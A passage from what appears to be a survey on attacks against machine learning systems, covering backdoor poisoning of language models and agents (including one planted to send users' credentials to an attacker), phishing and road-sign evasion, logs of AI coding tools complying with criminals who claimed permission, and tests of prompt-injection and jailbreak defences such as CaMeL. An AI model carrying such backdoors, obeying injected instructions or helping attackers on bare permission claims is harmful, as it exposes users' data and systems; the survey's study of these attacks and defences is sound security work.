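The cost of controlling a given percentage also varies widely between systems. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, for about $60. Controlling the same share of Gboard's phones would cost about 40,000 times as much.

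In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from huge amounts of text, mostly from the public web. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be somewhat harder to attack, because the attacker would need more poisoned documents.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on about 10 or 40. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, intended to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after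 a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, even though at 20 tokens per parameter the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

A developer who stated the threat model as a percentage of the training text would have missed this. For the 600-million-parameter model, 100 documents were about 0.0014% of the training text, and they did no harm. A developer who tested only that model might conclude that any smaller share is safe. But 250 documents were enough for the attack to work on the 13-billion-parameter model, where they were only 0.00016% of the text, about a ninth of the apparently safe share. If an attacker needed 0.1% of that model's text, they would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

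Part of the explanation may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text. Another likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence about what should follow the trigger. In federated learning, by contrast, every update from an honest participant counteracts the malicious updates to the same parameters.

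*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) uses a very simple network to calculate how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a share π of the data. In a model that cannot learn new features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker whose share is a hundred times smaller needs a trigger ten times as strong. In a model that learns features, it grows as π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger only about three times as strong. The theory makes the finding of a constant number less surprising but does not derive it, because the required strength still depends on the share.

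Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether a trigger made the model switch from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on selected examples of good behaviour. They poisoned the fine-tuning data so that the model would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

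The study does not show that 250 documents could compromise a finished commercial model. Its largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, describes producing gibberish as a low-stakes behaviour and notes that earlier researchers found it harder to implant backdoors that write insecure code or bypass safeguards.

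### Follow-up studies in 2026

The number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent, a model that can run commands, to send the user's credentials to an attacker when a trigger was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but backdoors became common from about 1,000. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a narrower test than that of Souly and colleagues. The attacker in this study was the model's publisher, who controls all of the training.

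The share of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When at most half the examples were poisoned, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When more than half were poisoned, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to implant the behaviour, but not so many that the model often misbehaves without the trigger.

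The percentage of poisoned data also remains a useful measure for attacks that aim to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text when a share ε of their training data was corrupted. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was approximately Cε^a. They proved that the exponent a would normally be 2 if the training objective responded smoothly to poisoning and the clean model had reached its optimum, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and varied with model size and training time. The damage still falls as the poisoned share shrinks, so adding clean text helps against this kind of attack.

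Two studies tested whether poisoning survives later training. In one, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch and then turned them into agents using only clean data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts containing the trigger. The figure was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. A rarer kind of trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts in the largest model.

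That 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rarer trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, though this was a single run. All the models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data matters. Later training on clean data does not reliably remove the effects of poisoning, at least when the attacker has a large amount of poisoned text.

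In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with model size. They used poisoned text to make models favour one company over a competitor. After further training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The behaviours and training methods differed too much between the two studies to say whether larger commercial models would be more or less vulnerable.

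Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text reaches a training set. They simulated comments on public web pages and passed them through the filters that developers use. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Together, these rates give each page a 0.13% chance of carrying a planted comment into the data, so an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones in. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. But the simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect.

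Anthropic argues that getting text into the training set is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number of documents they need, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has acted. Ordinary data processing can also help. Graf and colleagues found that using a model to rewrite web text before training removes the kind of gibberish that Souly and colleagues planted, but leaves about two-thirds of false claims.

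Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, since no filter can guarantee clean data. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that does this. In their test, it caught every malicious command and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. The malicious commands were all the same, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch others.

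## Phishing filters and road-sign readers in real use

Studies of federated learning often assume more attackers than a large service is likely to face. Research on evasion can also overrate attackers. Its usual threat model assumes an attacker who computes gradients through a single model and changes the input as little as possible. Field studies mostly find attackers who blur a logo or make a false claim, and who have to get past a system in which the model is only one part.

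*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on machine learning attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% included experiments on a real system.

### What phishers did to a commercial filter

A phishing page imitates a company's website to collect passwords. Visual filters look for pages that resemble a known brand's website but have the wrong address. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a security company's filter that combines several image classifiers, including ones that identify logos and ones that find login forms. Based on a confidence score, the filter blocks a page, allows it, or sends it to human analysts if the case is uncertain.

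The researchers drew their sample from those uncertain cases:

1. They chose the 40 domains that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The filter had marked 9,174 inputs as uncertain that month, out of hundreds of thousands.
2. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. This took 4,600 screenshots. They discarded the rest as unlike the training data for other reasons, such as a brand's new logo.
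3. They then worked out what had probably confused the filter on each of the 100 pages.

| Evasion | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
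| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one trick. Many of the tricks stop software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". None of these tricks requires gradients, although the researchers admit they cannot prove how an attacker made a particular page.

The sample also leaves out the most successful evasions, because analysts never saw the phishing pages that the filter classified as harmless with high confidence. The study therefore describes the pages that came close to evading the filter and cannot measure how many evaded it completely.

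Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, directly measured how often detectors miss phishing pages, though they tested published detectors and not a commercial one. They collected 451,514 phishing pages that security companies, banks and others had reported. Six detectors missed an average of 38.6% of the pages that imitated brands on their reference lists. Adding more versions of the brands' logos and pages to those lists lowered the average to 33.8%.

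The researchers then examined 1,000 missed pages for each detector. Of those missed by Phishpedia, which matches logos, 19.4% had an outdated logo, 15.7% had a changed logo background and 8.8% had no logo. The outdated logos may not be deliberate evasion, since a phisher could have copied an old page.

Another 26.4% of Phishpedia's misses had logos that looked like the real ones. Ji and colleagues examined 206 of these and found that 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the detection threshold of 0.83. They suggest that attackers may be adjusting logos to stay below the threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because any logo that Phishpedia fails to match must score below the threshold, whether or not an attacker adjusted it.

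A controlled test shows why phishers might not use gradient attacks. The researchers altered well-known brands' logos on pages with misspelled addresses. Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of the pages with unaltered logos, 58.3% after a PGD attack on the logo, 32.2% after the logo was blurred, and 11.4% after it was removed. Blurring a logo also takes only seconds. However, a gradient attack tailored more closely to Phishpedia might evade it more often, and a page without a logo may fool fewer people.

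### The system around the model

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, found that these systems often violated the assumptions behind published defences:

- Defences usually assume that the attacker can edit pixel values directly. In many of the systems, an attacker would have to place an object in front of a camera or project an image into the scene.
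- Defences assume that the changes are small, but nothing stops a real attacker from making large ones.
- Researchers usually test one model by itself. In the deployed systems, many vulnerabilities came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next model processed it anyway.
- A benchmark fixes the attacker's abilities in advance, whereas real attackers adapt.

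Evtimov and colleagues concluded that no known defence guaranteed protection against the most likely attacks. They also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and parameter of the system. Refusing further inputs after several suspicious ones can therefore protect a system by limiting retries.

Facebook's defences against spam have four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company. The first detects automated activity, which also hinders attacks that need many queries. The second detects fake or stolen accounts, and the third detects behaviour unlike that of ordinary users, such as acting unusually fast. Only the fourth checks the content, with the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer who fails typically cannot tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may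 respond with a ban, a test for bots or no immediate action. Some of this protection depends on secrecy, which Carlini and colleagues advise defenders not to rely on.

In a 2021 contest, participants could freely query seven phishing detectors while altering the code of ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest queries but finished on day 42, while the person who used 608 finished on day 12, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

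In a malware contest the year before, the winning defence stopped 77% of the malware that attackers submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, mainly by hiding each one inside another program.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the hard part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognisable pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that many research papers describe a subtler attacker. Someone who attacks a single company once may not produce enough examples for Sophos to find a pattern.

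Extra components can also give attackers new ways to evade a detector. PhishIntention, a detector related to Phishpedia, also checks whether a page asks for login details. In Ji and colleagues' tests, it raised no false alarms on 2,500 legitimate pages, while Phishpedia wrongly flagged 16.2% of them. But PhishIntention caught only 49.1% of a sample of phishing pages, compared with 57.2% for Phishpedia. A phisher can avoid the extra check by showing a QR code instead of a login form.

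Repairs can also be slow. Evtimov and colleagues describe systems that had to keep an old model running beside its replacement until the new one had processed enough data. They recommend putting separate defences in front of the model, because engineers can update these more quickly.

### Road signs in commercial cars

Many cars use a camera to read road signs. Researchers had designed stickers that stop a detector from recognising a sign, but tested them mainly on research models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three of these attacks on four recent car models from brands that sell well in the US.

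The researchers assumed that the attacker could not see inside the car's software, so they designed each sticker using one of two public models. They then drove at 5 mph past altered STOP and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. Two of the cars could read STOP signs and three could read speed limits, which made five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two public models, there were 30 combinations, and the researchers tested each one three times.

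Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the STOP-sign reader of the same car. The other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models that had not been used to design the stickers. The original results predicted poorly which attacks would work. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed against every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

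Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any one combination reliably. An attack that works half the time has a 12.5% chance of failing three times in a row. But all 84 runs of the other 28 combinations failed, so it is unlikely that many of those attacks work half the time.

The low average offers little protection to owners of the vulnerable car. Two of the six stickers tried on its STOP-sign reader worked every time, and testing one car model took the researchers a little over two hours. An attacker who rented the same model could probably find a working sticker in an afternoon.

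### How a car's memory affects an attack

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a feature they call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still had the sign in memory and appeared to clear it only after passing its location.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the car throughout its approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a fake sign has to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds on each with probability x. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

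$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m, \qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1-(1-x)^m.$$

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker has a 3% chance of hiding a real sign and a 97% chance of making the car register a fake one. The usual measure, which averages success over all the video frames, would give 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues used a version of this calculation to reassess the three hiding attacks on research models:

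| Attack | Average success per frame, full access to the model (%) | Estimated success with memory, full access (%) | Estimated success with memory, unseen models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ (2018) | 56.8 | 6.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1 | 45.1 | 12.4 |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5 | 5.2 | 11.0 |

Fake signs made with the SIB method had an estimated success rate of 64.2% on unseen models, about five times the rate for hiding a sign. The researchers did not test fake signs on the cars, but the cars' memory of signs they have detected probably makes hiding a sign harder and planting a fake one easier.

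The estimates for hiding attacks may be too low because a sticker that fools a detector at one distance may be more likely to fool it at the next. Multiplying the probabilities would then overstate the protection. Memory cannot explain all the results from the cars, since the only car without it resisted all six stickers and the car that two stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' detectors must matter too, but the manufacturers do not publish how the detectors work.

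Evtimov and colleagues saw similar instability in their tests of physical attacks. A model's predictions varied greatly from one video frame to the next, and the researchers suggested treating this inconsistency as a warning of an attack.

### Plain claims of permission

Criminals who use language models also rely on simple methods. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses logs of prompts that attackers left on computers running AI coding tools. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or technical tricks to get past the models' safeguards. Usually, the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

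Some attackers said they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking contest. Others split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, or wrote a claim of permission into a file the model read in every session. In one case, a model labeled a bulk emailer's plan "phishing-adjacent", then retracted the warning after the emailer replied that the recipients were former users of the site.

Some models refused, but not always in time. One model wrote the basic software for flooding websites with traffic before it began to resist the attacker, who controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs. Another attacker switched to a model without safeguards after being refused.

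These claims pose a different problem from a blurred logo, because a legitimate security tester might type exactly the same words, and the model cannot tell from the words alone whether they are true. Making the model less sensitive to changes in wording would not help, so someone has to check the claim, or the surrounding system has to limit what the model can do. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports similar advice from Cisco's Biasini, who urges companies to log what AI agents do on their networks and set traps for them.

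Cisco Talos does not say how many logs it collected or what share of harmful requests succeeded. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, so more skilled attackers may be missing from the sample.

Attacks hidden in web pages are often crude too. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into material that a language model will read, to turn the model against its user's intent. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 embedded instructions on 11,700 pages. A few templates accounted for most of them. Not all were malicious, since some site owners only wanted to protect their content or detect bots. In 5,200 tests on 13 models, smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. Keeping the page's structure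 lowered the rate, so here too the software around the model provided some protection.

### Easier routes or missing records

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Attackers may rarely need such methods because easier ones work, or successful evasions may seldom be recorded.

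There is good evidence that attackers use easier methods than gradient attacks. The phishing pages contained many simple tricks, blurring a logo worked better than a standard gradient attack, and the people in Cisco Talos' logs mostly just claimed that they had permission.

Successful evasions are also probably undercounted, since victims may never notice them and companies have little reason to publicise them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) says that attacks on machine learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise. Ji and colleagues could count their detectors' misses only because someone else had already reported the pages. Some attackers do target the model itself. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has observed an attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements by hiding instructions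 in a web page.

Both explanations are probably true, but they concern different questions. Nobody knows how many evasions succeed, though almost certainly more do than are recorded. The attackers in the unrecorded cases did not necessarily use gradients, and simple tricks may account for many of those cases as well.

Neither explanation implies that the models are robust. Some argue that most organisations do not need a robust model, as discussed in "How much robustness is enough". The field evidence supports this only while attackers have easier methods available and more sophisticated ones are hard to carry out. If defenders learned to recognise blurred logos, phishers would have more reason to try gradient-based attacks.

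Sophisticated attacks may also be getting cheaper. One attacker in Cisco Talos' logs, whom the researchers judged to be a novice-to-intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords and other secrets. The system had a list of 9,180 targets and collected data from 54 of them. AI could similarly make it cheaper to build the varied attack tools that Berlin considered the main expense in 2022.

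## Defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, tested again by stronger attackers

The criminals in Cisco Talos' logs mostly claimed to have permission, so their results are weak evidence of how well language models' defences would work against a more determined attacker. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Defences that limit what the model can do have held up better, but they depend on assumptions of their own.

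### Two problems and four kinds of defence

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past its safeguards. The attacker is the user, who typically wants information the model would otherwise refuse to give. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in what the model reads, and the user is the victim. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, describes how researchers used hidden text in ordinary web pages to deceive OpenAI's web-browsing assistant Atlas within hours of its release.

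Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, writes that there is no known reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of that stream and apply them safely to another. Developers use four main kinds of defence:

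- Instructions in the prompt mark which text is untrusted, or repeat the user's request after it. They assume that the model will heed these reminders whatever the untrusted text contains.
- Training on known attacks teaches the model to resist them. It assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the training data.
- Filters look for attacks in the model's input or for harmful content in its output. They assume that attacks look different from harmless text.
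- Limits in the surrounding software restrict which actions the model can take and what data it can send. As *AutoDojo* (2026) points out, they don't have to recognise an injection, but they need a clear specification of what the system is supposed to do.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested three defences based on prompting, three on training, four on filters and two on a hidden check. They used four kinds of adaptive attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search, and a contest with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

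| Defence | Kind | Success rate of the adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | above 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | above 95 |
| RPO | Prompt | 98 |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100 |
| StruQ | Training | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96 |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter | above 90 |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | 100 |
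| MELON | Hidden check | 76, or 95 if the attacker knows the defence |

Several of these tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles email, payments, messages and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. AgentDojo's own fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The researchers followed each defence's original test procedure, and these procedures differed, so the rates in the table should not be read as a ranking.

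Keeping MELON's design secret added little protection. It lowered the attack success rate by 19 points, but an attacker who knew nothing about the design still succeeded three times out of four.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for the filters, a view of the filter's confidence score. A company could hide that score and ban suspicious accounts. But the people in the contest had only limited information, and together they succeeded in every case the researchers evaluated, including a subset of scenarios where automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. They did not try to measure how much effort each attack takes. That effort matters for safeguards such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, covered in "Claude Fable 5 and the safeguards on frontier language models".

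### Why a fixed test set measures the wrong quantity

Suppose a test has a set of harmful goals G and a fixed list of attacks A. Let s(a, g) be 1 if attack a achieves goal g and 0 if it fails. The usual test reports an average over the list, but an attacker needs only one attack that works, out of the much larger set S of everything they could write:

$$\text{fixed test} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}s(a,g), \qquad \text{worst case} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\max_{a \in S}s(a,g).$$

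The worst case is the same robust risk used for image classifiers, with text instead of pixels, and in both settings researchers can only estimate it by running attacks.

A public contest illustrates how far apart average and worst-case results can be. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 0.5% of attempts succeeding, but participants still achieved the harmful goal at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios (35%). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of attempts succeeded, including at least one in each of the 37 scenarios. Real attackers would usually find it harder, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they needed to cause.

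Fixed lists of attacks also go out of date. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 with no added defence resisted all 949 injected test cases, so a worthless defence added to that model would have a perfect score. The researchers warn that the result does not show general robustness, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large contests. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports that AgentDojo's fixed attacks breached undefended agents in only a small minority of scenarios, but an attacker who adapted to the agents' behaviour compromised them.

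Developers still publish defences tested only on fixed attacks. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that inserts punctuation into prompts at learned positions. They tested it on 33 models and 22 types of attack, and the most common harmfulness score fell from 10 out of 10 to 2. They explicitly do not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the insertion rule. *AutoDojo* offers a better test because it generates new injections against each defence.

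### Predicting how a defence will fail

An attack that breaks the assumption behind a defence can defeat it without being adaptive. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six jailbreak defences on six open models. Before examining the data, they wrote down each defence's assumption and predicted what the results would look like if it were false. Their 100 single-turn prompts, taken from more than 40 public sources, read like ordinary language and succeeded 13.3% of the time without any defence.

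| Defence | What it assumes about attacks | Predicted sign of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (changes random characters in several copies and takes a vote) | Small changes to a short added ending break them | Success rate no lower than without a defence | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check (deletes text from the end and checks the rest) | They sit in a short added ending | Same success rate however much it deletes | 13.2% at all three settings |
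| Self-Denoised Smoothing (hides words and has the model restore them) | Restoring the text removes them | Results follow the undefended model | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing (rewords the prompt and takes a vote) | Rewording removes them but keeps the meaning | Success rate no lower than without a defence | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter (blocks statistically unusual text) | They look unusual | Almost no detections | None in 3,000 records |
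| Sequential monitor (adds up signs of harm over a conversation) | Harmful turns look suspicious | Rare or late alarms | Caught 12.1% of jailbreaks |

SmoothLLM applies randomised smoothing to text, and its guarantee has the same kind of limit as the image certificates. The guarantee covers only attacks that fail once a certain number of characters change. A role-play scenario still works with a few misspellings, so the guarantee does not apply to it. Semantic Smoothing has a deeper problem, because it rewords prompts while preserving their meaning, and an attack that depends only on meaning still works after the rewording.

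A separate test of the sequential monitor used 6,000 conversations in which the attacker spread the request over four turns. The monitor raised an alarm in 15.1% of the conversations that did not end in a jailbreak, a higher rate than in those that did. Some of the alarms in conversations without a jailbreak may have been for failed attacks. DeepSeek-r1 had refused all 100 single-turn prompts without a defence, but 75.7% of these longer conversations jailbroke it, so a model's resistance to one form of attack is a poor guide to its resistance to another.

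Pratap and colleagues also conclude that defences can make models less safe, because SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. The evidence is weak. Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, but a filter that only blocks prompts cannot make a model more willing to answer them. Changes of that size probably reflect variation between runs or scoring errors. The increase on Phi-4 was larger, but it was the largest of 30 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Four of the six models refused every prompt from the start, so the single-turn results rest mostly on the other two.

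### Checking the output in application code

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's instructions and had another model try to extract them. The attacking model made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. The study compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells AI testing.

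After 25 rounds, most of the defences still looked strong. None had given up everything, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt had kept the leak rate to 0.4%. With more time, the attacker got past every defence that relied on the model or screened its input:

| Defence | Round of the first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
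| Marking the user's text as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
| Repeating the rules at both ends | 277 |

The two configurations with an output filter had no leaks in 500 rounds. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. Three runs of 5,000 attacks on each configuration also produced no leaks. (The study gives the total as 15,000, although six such runs make 30,000.) Removing the filter from the configuration that combined all the defences led to 23 minor leaks in 5,000 attacks.

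The perfect score is weak evidence that the filter prevents leaks. The filter searches replies for exact pieces of text, and the program that scored the leaks searches for almost the same text, so the test could hardly have found a leak. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and also count as safe.

The filter guarantees that replies will not contain the listed text, whatever the prompt. But the operator wants to stop the attacker from learning the secret in any form. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that the filter does not ensure this, and they recommend keeping secrets out of prompts wherever possible.

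### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It controls the agent's actions as well as its replies, and builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text.

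This arrangement separates control flow (which actions the agent takes and in what order) from data flow (the information passed between them). Text in an email cannot add an action to the plan, but it can still corrupt the data, for example by making the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of a colleague's.

To deal with corrupted data, CaMeL has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and gives every value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies.

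Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

1. The privileged model reads only this request. It writes a program that finds the notes, extracts the name and address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The interpreter fetches the notes and tags them as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and Bob's address. Both inherit the untrusted tag.
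4. The interpreter fetches the document, whose own tag lists who may read it.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy. If the address is a known one that may receive the document, the email goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

If an attacker plants instructions in the notes to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program contains no such step. If the attacker replaces Bob's address, the check in step 5 should catch it. If they change the document's name, Bob may receive the wrong file, and the policy will allow this as long as he has permission to read it.

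*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss can be much larger. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with two newer models. It completed 67% and 71% of them without security policies, and 37.5% with policies for both models. The sample is small, but the researchers cite a similar result for messaging tasks, where a comparable system completed 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them. Some tasks require the agent to act on the contents of an untrusted file, which a strict policy forbids.

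Asking the user to approve such actions would recover some of the lost tasks. But the CaMeL paper acknowledges that people who are constantly asked for approval tend to start agreeing to everything.

### If the request is not trustworthy

CaMeL assumes that the request comes from the user and contains nothing planted by an attacker. A user can undermine this assumption by asking the agent to do whatever a document says. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker supplies the file. Tracking where the data came from cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case, and Garby and colleagues found that four independently built systems have trouble with similar cases.

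The assumption also fails when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A database agent fetched the records, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a notification agent sent the message. The first two agents treated an instruction planted in the records as untrusted data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's privileged model treated that request as coming from a trusted user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

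The researchers proved that this can happen in any such hierarchy with at least two agents and one untrusted source, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results to each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and its interpreter stops the two from mixing. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fixed, so an attacker who targeted the gap between agents that use CaMeL separately would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time.

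On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered those two models' rates by less than one further point. Most failures occurred because an agent had to fix its plan before seeing any data and could not add a step later, even if the data made one necessary. The researchers ran all these tests without security policies, which might have lowered the rates further.

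### If the policies are wrong or incomplete

A policy can approve a message's destination without checking its contents. Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent tasks that included uploading a status report to an approved service, along with planted text containing an instruction to send a secret to the same service. They did not test CaMeL, but a CaMeL policy that checked only the recipient would leave the same gap.

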